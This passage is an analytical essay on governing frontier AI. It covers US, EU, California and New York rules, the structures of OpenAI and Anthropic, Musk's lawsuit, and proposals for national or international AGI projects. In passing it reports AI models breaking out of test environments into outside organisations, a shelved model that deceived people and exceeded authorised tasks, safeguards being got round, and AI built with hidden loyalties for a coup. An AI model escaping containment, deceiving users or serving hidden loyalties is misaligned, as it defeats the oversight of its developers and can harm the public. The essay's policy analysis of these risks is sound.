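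In November 2023 the Commerce Department set up its own AI Safety Institute. Longterm Wiki's *EU AI Office* puts its initial budget at $10 million, less than a tenth of the British sum. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their models before release. These agreements were voluntary, and the institute had no power to inspect a company that refused.

President Trump repealed Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than 15 months after Biden signed it. In June 2025 Lutnick, his commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to test models for national security risks and guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The center kept its voluntary agreements and still had no power to compel anyone.

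Republicans in Congress also tried to stop states from regulating AI where the federal government had not. The House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December 2025 Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot override a state law by itself, so the laws remained in force unless a court or Congress decided otherwise.

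### California and New York

California's legislature passed the most ambitious American bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. Musk supported it, OpenAI opposed it, and Anthropic said after it was amended that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and that smaller ones used in risky settings might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed a narrower law, SB 53. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law.

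| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Vetoed, September 2024 | In force since January 2026 | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
| Main target | Models costing over $100 million to train | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million |
| Time to report a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours |
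| Outside audits | Yes | No | No |
| Ban on unreasonably dangerous releases | Yes | No | No |
| Largest fine | 10 percent of the model's computing cost, 30 percent for repeat violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

California's SB 53 makes large developers publish a safety plan and follow it, describe each new frontier model when they release it, and report serious incidents to the state's emergency services office. It also protects employees who report dangers. California gave oversight to existing offices instead of creating a new regulator with its own budget, while New York is adding an office to its financial regulator.

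These are mainly disclosure laws. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of any company that SB 53 covers in full. A company that cares only about money will pay the fine and go fast if doing so brings in even 1 percent more revenue. The published plans are useful despite the small fine, because they give journalists, customers and courts a promise to hold the company to. But a weak plan doesn't help, and the law lets each company decide what its plan contains.

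### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), every provider must document its model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also deal with the risk of large-scale harm, including chemical and biological attacks, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the AI. The law presumes that a model carries such risks if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order.

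The EU's AI Office can demand information, inspect models and order their withdrawal, which gives it stronger powers than any American or British body set up for frontier AI. Its staff can also interview a company's employees, according to *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026). Lawfare calculates that a fine of 3 percent of turnover would cost Alphabet, Google's parent company, more than €9 billion. That is enough to change whether a large company decides to go fast, provided it believes the Commission would impose the fine.

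Companies can simplify their dealings with the office by signing a voluntary code of practice that sets out how to comply. The Commission has said it will trust signatories more and ask other companies more questions. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed, X has signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta has refused, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*. If a company under investigation offers to fix a serious risk, the Commission can make that offer legally binding and close the case. This could bring quick improvements or let a company avoid a fine by making vague promises.

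The first serious test is the AI Office's investigation of OpenAI, over the Hugging Face break-in, and of Anthropic, over a model that got into three outside organisations. Both companies gave the office documents voluntarily. The office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, Constantin reports, citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Among other things, officials wanted to know whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

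But OpenAI and Anthropic were testing these models, and the AI Act exempts research. Lawyers told reporters that this exemption puts testing out of the law's reach. If they are right, the law applies once a company sells a model but not while the company is testing it. That would be a serious gap, because an agent that breaks out during a test can do as much damage as one that a customer has bought.

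The AI Office began with €46.5 million, less than half of what the British institute had, though it has much more to do. A 2026 revision of the act made it the sole supervisor of AI products whose maker also built the underlying model, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Wilson Sonsini notes that the same revision postponed most of the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as in hiring, but did not change the duties for general-purpose models.

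### Would the companies capture their regulator?

The economist George Stigler argued in his classic paper *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that an industry usually obtains regulation for its own benefit, because the state can do things for it that the market will not, such as keeping out new competitors. A few companies with a lot at stake are more likely to organise and lobby than millions of consumers who each have little at stake, as Olson's theory of groups also predicts. One of Stigler's examples was the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the 1930s, which tended to be stricter where railways carried freight over short distances and so faced more competition from lorries.

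Regulatory capture is a risk in frontier AI because a handful of very rich companies know much more than the officials overseeing them. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that capture often develops through ordinary contact, as regulators come to defer to the people who understand the subject. Costly rules can also protect the largest companies from smaller rivals. Anderljung and Korinek accept this and suggest subsidising smaller developers and enforcing antitrust law.

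Ball worries at least as much about other industries. Teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies all stand to lose from AI, and a single powerful regulator would give them one place to lobby against it. They might ask it to require licensed professionals to review any AI output that competes with professional work. This could protect some patients and clients, but it would also protect the reviewers' incomes.

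The evidence so far on whether AI companies have captured their regulators is mixed. California dropped outside audits and the ban on dangerous releases after companies fought SB 1047, and the EU wrote its code of practice with the companies it would apply to. But Newsom had other reasons for vetoing the bill, and the EU could hardly have written a usable code without consulting anyone who had trained a frontier model. Meta's refusal to sign also suggests that the code is not simply what the industry wanted.

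The risk that an industry will capture its regulator is a weaker argument against regulation than it first appears, because companies with no regulator already set their own rules. The argument is strong when the state can decide who may enter the market, since a captured licensing agency could shut out a safer newcomer. If the law only requires companies to disclose information, the industry has much less to gain from capturing the regulator.

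### Slow laws and scarce experts

Musk was right that regulation takes years. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, but the AI Office could not enforce its rules for frontier models until August 2026. ChatGPT's release in between forced lawmakers to rewrite the bill at a late stage. Enforcement can be slow too. The Commission opened a case against X under its law on online platforms in December 2023 and issued its first fine, of €120 million, two years later. In the United States, Biden's order took effect much faster than a statute could have, but his successor revoked it simply by signing another order.

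A law can also use the wrong measure to decide what to regulate. Ball argues that thresholds based on computing power missed some early reasoning models that were plainly at the frontier, because those models gained much of their ability from a later stage of training. He would regulate the company as a whole, including models it uses only internally. SB 53 and the RAISE Act move partly in this direction by adding a revenue test.

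The shortage of experts may be harder to fix. In 2025 the AI Office advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, according to Transformer, while technical staff at leading AI companies could earn millions. The office could hire only EU citizens, was under pressure to balance 27 nationalities, and hired so slowly that some applicants accepted other jobs. At least two of its staff left for the British institute that year.

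By 2026 the office had grown to more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. McNeil reports that the Commission added another 38 people in July. But one member of the European Parliament had wanted at least 200 in the compliance and safety units alone. Britain's experience suggests that a government can hire good people if it relaxes its rules on pay and nationality. A rich country can afford to do this, since a few hundred experts on $300,000 a year would cost around $100 million.

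### Where national law stops

If a government can fine only one of the two companies in the game, that company becomes careful, its foreign rival goes fast, and their payoffs change from 2 each to 1 and 4. The fine makes one company safer but gives the lead to the company that takes more risks. This is why opponents of American regulation so often mention China.

A country with a large market can avoid some of this by regulating what companies sell there, wherever they are based. The EU does this, and Hadfield's register of models would work the same way. A company facing such a rule must weigh the cost of complying against the value of the market, so the EU has much more leverage than Britain would have alone. The EU also has to withstand political pressure from the Trump administration, which has criticised its digital rules. It recently announced an €890 million fine against Google under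 one of those rules.

Control over sales doesn't stop a company from leaving the European market and continuing to train its model, which criminals can then use from abroad to attack a European bank. Some developers also publish their models for anyone to download, and no order can recall those copies. Anderljung and Korinek cite a study in which researchers removed the safety filters from one of Meta's published models for less than $200.

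An international agreement would deal with the foreign rival directly. In November 2023, 28 governments, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm but did not bind them to act. Ball sees no path at present to a binding treaty and thinks the United States should build a system at home that other countries could later adopt.

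### Ball's private certifiers

Ball would have the government supervise private inspectors instead of inspecting the companies itself. A public commission would license several private bodies. Each would write its own safety standards and audit the developers that chose to join it. A certified developer could not be sued for harm that its customers caused by misusing its models. It would lose that protection if it acted recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence.

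Ball defends the exemption by comparing AI to the telephone network. If a fraudster uses a phone to cheat thousands of people, the victims cannot sue the phone company. He also thinks lawsuits compensate people inefficiently, since only about half of the money reaches the victims. Under his exemption, developers would still be liable for what happens inside their own operations, including a model escaping from a test, so it would not have protected OpenAI from a lawsuit by Hugging Face.

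In the race game, the exemption rewards careful companies. If the reward is worth more than 1, companies will choose to be careful whatever their rivals do. But victims of misuse lose their right to sue. The incentive is also weakest for the worst disasters, because a company cannot pay more in damages than it owns and so has little reason to seek protection from larger claims. Ball suggests that lawmakers could end the exemption above a certain level of harm, such as $500 million. That would be fairer to victims but would make joining less attractive.

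The main weakness of the plan is that developers choose their own certifier and may prefer a lenient one. Ball answers that the commission can revoke a negligent certifier's licence, which would remove protection from every developer it had certified. Careful developers would therefore avoid a certifier with careless clients. This might work with many small certifiers. But if one body had certified most of the industry, the commission would hesitate to revoke its licence, because companies that had done nothing wrong would lose their protection too. Companies might then join the largest certifier because its licence would be the least likely to be revoked.

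Ball expects Congress to underfund any public regulator. He points to the office that enforces chip export controls, which has lacked money and modern computers despite support from both parties. He thinks philanthropists would readily fund private certifiers. That would solve the funding problem, but the inspectors of frontier AI might then depend on the same few donors as the researchers do.

In *On Private Governance*, an earlier Hyperdimensional essay, Ball admits that private governance requires some trust in the AI field and calls this a risk worth taking. He compares writing AI rules now to arguing about environmental permits on a spacecraft bound for Mars. A reader replied that permits would quickly become urgent if someone planned to poison the colony's water. That objection is fair, because many proposed AI rules are meant to prevent deaths. Ball's stronger argument is that nobody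 yet knows which rules would do so, and several certifiers trying different methods may learn faster than one agency.

### Hadfield's regulatory markets

Ball took much of this idea from Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Their version, which they call regulatory markets, is compulsory. The government sets the result it wants, for example that a model must not help a terrorist build a biological weapon more than existing tools do. Licensed private regulators then work out which tests and safeguards would achieve it. Every developer must hire one of these regulators and follow its rules, and a regulator that fails to achieve the result can lose its licence.

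Hadfield compares this with FINRA, a private body that regulates American stockbrokers under a federal agency's supervision. FINRA has no competitors, but Hadfield wants several regulators to compete for customers, which would give investors a reason to pay for better ways of testing AI. This would bring private money into safety work without relying on anyone's generosity.

The private regulators would also compete to be cheap and undemanding. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks selling risky securities paid for the ratings. Hadfield replies that a regulator caught failing loses all of its customers at once, and thinks private regulators would probably be no more prone to capture than a public agency, and perhaps less.

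This approach depends on whether the government can tell when a private regulator is failing. Officials can judge this for self-driving cars by counting crashes, but it is much harder for biological weapons, because years without an attack might mean either that the safeguards work or that nobody has tried. By the time officials had clear evidence of failure, revoking the regulator's licence would come too late. They would therefore have to judge the quality of the regulator's tests, and Hadfield acknowledges that there is no established science for doing so. A government using such a market would still need its own experts, much like those at Britain's institute, with a legal right to inspect the private regulators' work.

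## What became of the companies founded to make AI safe

OpenAI was founded in 2015, and Anthropic in 2021, on the idea that a founder who controls a frontier AI company can make it careful without waiting for a law. But frontier models now cost billions of dollars a year to build, and the people who supply that money usually want a return. Both companies adopted unusual legal structures to protect their purpose, and both have since loosened their original promises.

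### Why OpenAI could not live on donations

OpenAI's first safeguard was a bylaw Altman planned in November 2015, requiring the non-profit's board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. Musk doubted the structure and thought an ordinary company with a non-profit beside it would probably be better, according to emails on OpenAI's website.

In June 2017 Sutskever explained to Musk why money was about to matter more. Until recently, a large cluster of computers let a laboratory run many experiments at once but could not speed up a single big one, so a university could compete with Google. Researchers had now learned to spread one experiment over hundreds of chips. The smallest competitive cluster was 10 to 100 times larger as a result, and OpenAI needed ten times as many chips within two months.

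OpenAI's leaders concluded that they would need billions of dollars a year, far more than they thought a non-profit could raise. They considered selling a new cryptocurrency, but Musk refused to support it because he expected it to ruin OpenAI's credibility. In July 2017 Brockman proposed that OpenAI be a research non-profit until the end of that year, become a for-profit company in 2018, and later become a "Government project", with question marks in place of a date. By January 2018 he had sounded out possible backers. He told Musk that they had some appetite for donations and a "very large appetite for investments".

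### Musk's terms

Musk demanded a majority of the shares in the new for-profit company, between 50 and 60 percent according to a message from a go-between. In September 2017 his wealth manager registered a company for the purpose. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control" but that this would change quickly, as the board grew to 12 or 16 people and his influence settled at about 25 percent.

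Sutskever and Brockman nearly accepted Musk's terms. On 20 September they wrote to him that the terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI" (an AI as capable as people at most tasks), and that OpenAI existed partly to prevent an "AGI dictatorship". In the same email, they asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and admitted that the prospect of making money within two or three years had kept them from pressing the question of control. Musk replied nine minutes later that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying.

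The emails OpenAI selected show that two people who thought they were deciding the future of humanity had put off the hardest question because their shares looked good. The selection probably flatters the company, so this unflattering admission about money is the most believable part.

Musk next proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla, whose profits could fund it. The staff did not want to work at Tesla, and he left the board in February 2018. That December he said OpenAI had no chance of staying relevant beside Google without a dramatic change, and told its leaders to raise "billions per year immediately or forget it". He underestimated OpenAI's chances, but it did need billions of dollars.

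### A company with a ceiling on profits

In March 2019 OpenAI announced a "capped-profit" company under the non-profit's control. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the non-profit. Altman later told Musk that the board could cancel all the equity if safety required it. Musk declined a stake.

The cap determined who would get the money if OpenAI became one of the most profitable companies in history, but it did nothing to slow the company down. The structure relied for that on the non-profit's directors, who could dismiss the chief executive and whose first duty was to the mission. Microsoft invested $13 billion between 2019 and 2023, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). This was nearly 100 times what all the donors had given, yet Microsoft had no vote on the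 board.

### The board dismisses Altman

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Altman, saying they no longer had confidence in his ability to lead. The four included Sutskever and Helen Toner, who worked at the Georgetown centre founded with Open Philanthropy's money. By Monday, Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and any employees who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 had threatened to leave. Altman returned as chief executive on 22 November, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

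The board had acted within its legal powers, but it could not force the staff to work for its preferred chief executive, or Microsoft to keep supplying computers to a company without employees. Many employees were also about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and they stood to lose the proceeds if the company collapsed.

The episode is weaker evidence that profit defeated safety. A law firm that reviewed it for the new board concluded in 2024 that a breakdown of trust, not concern about the safety of OpenAI's products, had led to Altman's dismissal. The directors explained their decision so poorly that even sympathetic employees had little reason to back them. Mira Murati, who was chief technology officer when Altman was dismissed, testified in 2026 that he had sown distrust among senior executives, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. She had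 still wanted him to stay because she thought OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart".

### What two attorneys general asked for

In late 2024 OpenAI proposed a reorganisation that would have ended the non-profit's control. It dropped that part in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California, where it is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated. These officials can sue when a charity's assets stop serving its purpose. OpenAI had reason to settle with them quickly because its largest new investor, the Japanese company SoftBank, could cut its investment if the reorganisation was not finished by the end of the year.

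The deal closed on 28 October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose along with profit. The ceiling on profits disappeared. In exchange the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the shares, and Microsoft held about 27 percent. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, published the conditions on which she would not object:

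- The foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission and not the shareholders' financial interests.
- A safety committee that belongs to the foundation can order changes to a model or stop its release.
- The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board, and within a year the foundation must have at least two directors who do not.
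- OpenAI must give the attorney general advance notice of major changes to its governance.

The fourth condition is the weakest, because nearly all the other directors may serve on both boards, and people rarely overrule their own decisions. The third is stronger than anything in California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act, neither of which lets anyone stop a release. It also complicates the account of private founders steering AI, since by 2025 their original safeguard, a board that could withhold a dangerous model, was enforceable because two elected officials had insisted on it.

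### What Musk's lawsuit decided

Musk, who had donated to OpenAI, went to court to enforce its purpose. He first sued in state court in February 2024, withdrew the case, and sued again in federal court that August. His complaint eventually contained 26 claims. Fortune (2026) reported that he dropped the fraud claims just before the trial, leaving only two. He argued that OpenAI's leaders had broken a charitable trust (a duty to use gifts for the purpose donors intended) and enriched themselves by doing so. He asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman, break up the for-profit company and return up to $150 billion to the non-profit.

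OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk's money had come without conditions, so there was no trust to enforce. They also told the jury that he had supported a for-profit company in 2017 and was now trying to hurt a competitor.

The court never ruled on any of this. On 18 May 2026 a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed. The jurors thought he had known for more than three years about the conduct he was suing over. The Decoder (2026) notes that their verdict form dealt only with the time limit. Musk called this a "calendar technicality" and promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

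The time limit on suing may be a technicality, but it would trouble other donors too. OpenAI changed in stages, with a for-profit arm in 2019, increasing investment from Microsoft after that, and a full reorganisation in 2025. A donor who sues at the first stage can show little harm, while one who waits until the change is obvious may be too late. Donors who want an enforceable purpose would do better to write it into the terms of the gift. California's attorney general declined to join Musk's suit, then got more from OpenAI by negotiating than Musk did at trial.

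The wider dispute between Musk and OpenAI continues. In its counterclaims, OpenAI (2025) accuses Musk of harassing it and making a sham bid for its assets. Musk answered 127 of its allegations in August 2026 and accused OpenAI of inequitable conduct, according to MLex's *Musk replies to Altman's US counterclaims about OpenAI breakup, other disputes* (2026). In June, a US judge dismissed a separate suit in which xAI accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets, as South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported.

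### How Anthropic's trust works

Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI, and they designed a different safeguard. Theirs was a for-profit company from the start, so they had no charity to convert. It is a public benefit corporation, and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, chooses some of its directors. Anthropic described the arrangement in September 2023:

1. The trust has up to five trustees, who may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. They serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, after consulting the company.
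2. The trust holds a special class of shares whose purpose is to elect and remove directors.
3. Its power grows with time and with the money Anthropic raises. It could choose one of five directors at first and was to choose three of five within four years at the latest.
4. The directors, once chosen, supervise the company and can replace its chief executive. The trustees do not run anything themselves, though Anthropic must tell them in advance about certain major decisions.

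The trustees and the board can usually change these rules together. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change them without the trustees' consent, and the required majority rises as the trust gains power. If the threshold were 85 percent, shareholders with a little over 15 percent of the votes could stop the rest from abolishing the trust. In 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, who studies AI companies' safety policies, complained that Anthropic had not published the threshold, so outsiders could not tell how secure the trustees were.

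In its early years, the trust showed little sign of acting as a watchdog. Its first trustees included Jason Matheny of RAND and Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, both from the small circle of people Open Philanthropy had funded. Both had left by the spring of 2024, Christiano to work at the American government's AI Safety Institute. The trust then chose Jay Kreps, who runs a data company, as a director in 2024, and Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. Neither had made a career in AI safety, though they may well be good directors.

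Nobody knows what would happen if the trust's directors dismissed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. OpenAI's staff and its main investor reversed a similar decision within five days. Anthropic's trustees have one advantage over OpenAI's old board, because investors and employees have known about the trustees' power since 2023 and bought shares or took jobs anyway. The trustees would still need most of the researchers to stay.

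In November 2026, Anthropic was preparing to list its shares on the stock market, which would affect its purpose in two opposite ways. Public shareholders would watch the share price every day, and a delayed model would cost them money at once. But listing would also make it easier for shareholders to sue the directors for ignoring the company's public purpose, as Delaware law allows in a public benefit corporation. Shareholders who sue a private company's directors must together own 2 percent of its shares, roughly what Tallinn owns, while $2 million worth is enough in a listed company. The law gives this right only to shareholders.

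### Anthropic's promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic also promised, in a published policy, to pause training if its models became dangerous faster than it could build safeguards for them. The pause would last until the safeguards caught up, and the promise did not depend on what other companies did.

Anthropic dropped that part in February 2026. Its new policy separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It said that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that it did not make sense to commit unilaterally with competitors "blazing ahead". The company now promises regular public reports on the risks of its models. It would still consider a delay if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the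 risk of catastrophe was significant.

The race between two companies in which a careful firm gets 1 and a fast one gets 2 describes this decision well. A firm that promises to be careful whatever its rival does is agreeing to take the lower payoff. Anthropic might say that it had expected governments to change the payoffs, and that by 2026 the American government had mostly declined to.

That is why a company would not want to pause alone, but it is a less convincing reason to give up the promise, which had some value even if Anthropic never used it. A government would find it hard to ignore a leading developer's announcement that it had stopped training because of alarming results in its own tests. The new condition is also easy to avoid, because when two or three companies are close together, each can say it isn't the leader.

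California's SB 53 could not prevent the change because it lets developers revise their safety plans if they explain any important revision within 30 days.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, published a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision. The Next Web reported that the signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Tallinn and others. By 24 November the organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures.

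Some signatories were safety researchers and others were accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster. They could agree that Anthropic's conduct does not match its warnings, but they were unlikely to agree on what it should do instead. The centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, became an adviser to Anthropic's rival xAI in 2023, which is relevant when judging the statement.

Anthropic can answer with the argument it made in February, that stopping alone would let someone worse take the lead. It can add that it withheld Mythos from general release in April, two months after dropping its promise, and that it supports a law under which the government could block unsafe models. These are fair points about whether Anthropic is better than its competitors, but the statement claims that the company isn't safe, which could be true even if it is the most careful developer. Anthropic comes close to conceding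 this in its February policy, which argues that no developer can make AI safe by itself.

### xAI, and Musk's second thoughts

*Elon Musk has regrets about ChatGPT* (Berger, 2023) reports that Musk said in 2023 he had been a "huge idiot" for letting go of OpenAI. He had founded xAI that March, the same month he signed an open letter asking every laboratory to pause training of the most powerful models for six months. xAI began as a public benefit corporation. CNBC reported in 2025 that the company had given up that status by May 2024 without announcing it. xAI merged with Musk's social network X in 2025 and is now part of SpaceX.

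xAI's record gives little support to the idea that a worried founder builds a careful company. In July 2025 it apologised after its chatbot, Grok, praised Adolf Hitler. At the 2026 trial, Musk conceded that xAI had "partly" used OpenAI's models to train its own, a method called distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers. He called this standard practice. If he is right, a careful company's rivals can copy some of its work soon after it sells access to a model, whatever they think of its safeguards.

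In July 2026 Musk told The Economist that founding OpenAI had sped up the AI race. He had reasons to think badly of OpenAI, since he was suing it and competing with it, but the remark also reflects badly on him. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* quotes him as saying in court that without him OpenAI "would not exist". Some evidence supports his claim about the race. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 pushed Google to release its own chatbot within months. Google already had the technology and might have released one anyway, though probably later.

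Musk's proposed solution has changed more than his view of the problem. In 2017 he wanted regulators to slow down every company at once. In the 2026 interview he proposed that the leading companies talk every few weeks and give one another a week or two to examine each new model before release (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*). The government would step in only if a company ignored a problem a rival had found. Musk doubted that officials who were not building frontier AI could judge whether a model was ready.

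Rivals have the skill to find flaws in one another's models, as Amazon showed by getting round Fable 5's safeguards. But Britain's institute had also got round them, so Musk's doubt about government experts looks too strong. Competitors also have a motive to exaggerate flaws to delay a launch, or to go easy on one another in the hope of the same treatment. The companies already have a voluntary body for sharing information about threats, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not xAI.

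### Caution that no law required

On one reading of this history, competition eroded every private safeguard that could have made a company fall behind its rivals. OpenAI stopped relying on donors and later removed its cap on profits. Its board lost the only serious dispute over who controlled the company. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause development, and xAI gave up its status as a public benefit corporation.

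The other reading is based on what the companies still do. Anthropic's 2023 policy set out in advance which dangerous abilities would trigger which safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within a year, and California later required large developers to have one. The state adopted a practice that private organisations had tried first, much as towns took over the libraries Carnegie had founded. Without those examples, a legislature in 2023 would have had trouble specifying what such a policy should contain.

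In a more recent example, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September 2026. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers and users intend. According to Reuters, The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had deceived people more and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. No American law would have stopped OpenAI from selling the model, though the company could have faced a fine under SB 53 if the release had broken its own published plan.

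By holding the model back, OpenAI missed a launch in a very competitive autumn, but it kept its position because a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. OpenAI also had a commercial reason for the decision, since customers dislike an agent that deceives them and exceeds its instructions. A model that was pleasant to use but could help someone make a biological weapon would be a harder test, because paying customers would have no complaint about it.

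The two readings are more compatible than they first appear. Companies have often kept precautions that meant losing a few weeks or a single product, and have dropped those that might have let a rival take a permanent lead. The first kind may be enough for a danger that appears in testing and that engineers can fix in two months, but it would not be enough for one that takes years to solve.

Early in its history, Anthropic held back a product and put itself at a serious commercial disadvantage. By the summer of 2022 it had trained a version of its chatbot, Claude, but decided not to release it, partly because it feared starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and gained 100 million users in about two months. Claude went on sale in March 2023.

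## Whether governments should run frontier AI themselves

A regulator can stop a company from selling a model, but it cannot tell the company's researchers what to work on next. A government that owned a frontier laboratory could do both, and could also keep funding a model it never meant to sell. As a middle option, a private company might build AI to a government's specification, as Lockheed Martin builds fighter jets. The minority shareholding that Altman has suggested would give the state much less control than such an arrangement.

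When a company develops AI and the government regulates it, the two have separate interests and each can expose the other's mistakes. Public ownership removes that safeguard. From 1946, the US Atomic Energy Commission both developed nuclear power and regulated its safety. Congress split it up in 1974, partly because critics thought the same agency could not do both jobs honestly.

### The case for a national project

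Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a state-led project in June 2024. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that "one way or another, the USG will be at the helm" within a few years, and that the leading labs would merge more or less voluntarily. He also thought this outcome was desirable.

His first reason is security. A company that guards its models like an ordinary technology firm will probably lose them to a determined foreign intelligence service. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that China has almost certainly penetrated all of America's frontier laboratories, and notes that a congressional commission on China has recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI". But government control doesn't guarantee secrecy. Soviet spies inside the original Manhattan Project passed on the design of the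 plutonium bomb. A government can also demand strict security from a company without owning it. The Pentagon, for example, vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance.

Aschenbrenner's second reason is that a single project would end the race between American companies and so have time to work on safety. The two-company race in the table supports him. A single owner of both companies would collect 6 units if both were careful and only 4 if both went fast, so it would slow them down without a fine. However, the merged project would then be in a race with China, with the same payoffs as in the table. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that describing AI as a struggle for national survival makes such a struggle more likely. Naming the project after the one that built the atomic bomb would also give Chinese officials a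 reason to hurry.

The third reason is democratic control. Aschenbrenner would rather have the world's most powerful technology under a president and a military chain of command than under the head of a start-up, and he expects the American constitution to restrain the president. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach quotes him as writing that American checks and balances "have held for over 200 years" and that he would almost never favour heavy government involvement in industry.

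His prediction is less secure than his argument. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* points out that armies depend on electricity, steel, explosives and computing, yet governments mostly buy them. Nuclear weapons are the exception, and they have no civilian customers. Frontier AI has hundreds of millions of civilian customers, which makes it expensive to take over. The US Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, and at the valuations under discussion in late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI together would cost about $3.4 trillion, or about 11 percent of annual US GDP.

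Even people who oppose a government-run frontier AI project may have reason to plan for one, because a government might start one in a crisis. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers a project under direct US government control and proposes seven safety features for it.

### An international laboratory

Several governments could build the most advanced AI together instead. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, weighs this idea in *An international project to develop AGI*, which includes a draft treaty in plain English. It followed this with *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), but presents most of that work as unfinished and does not plan to take it much further.

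A joint laboratory would answer the objection about China if China belonged to it. It would also make it harder for any one president to use the technology against political opponents, since officials from other countries would be working there. People often compare the idea to CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, which its member states fund and govern together. But CERN publishes its results, while a laboratory building dangerous AI would have to keep its models secret. A member state that copied a model could leave and continue the work alone.

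The members would also have to trust one another not to run secret projects at home. In 1946, the United States proposed an international authority to control dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union, which was building its own bomb, refused, in part because America would have kept its weapons until the controls were working. The country leading in AI would likewise have to decide when to give up its lead, and its rivals would have the same reason to doubt that it would. An agreement among allies would be easier to reach, but it would exclude China.

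### One project with no rivals

Forethought considered the narrower question of merging American and allied efforts in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). It found the overall effect very unclear, but tentatively guessed that merging would be bad because it would concentrate power. Companies with models of similar strength can detect one another's misconduct or help the authorities resist it. A single merged project would have no rival of similar strength to check whoever controlled it.

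A later Forethought report, *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), describes how a leader could use that position. Today even dictators need other people. Soldiers have to follow orders, civil servants have to carry out policies, and enough of them sometimes refuse. AI that outperformed people could remove this obstacle in three ways:

1. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to that person alone.
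2. The head of an AI project could build hidden loyalties into systems that other people then bought and trusted, including military robots.
3. A small group could keep the best models for itself and use them to plan, hack or design weapons better than anyone who opposed it.

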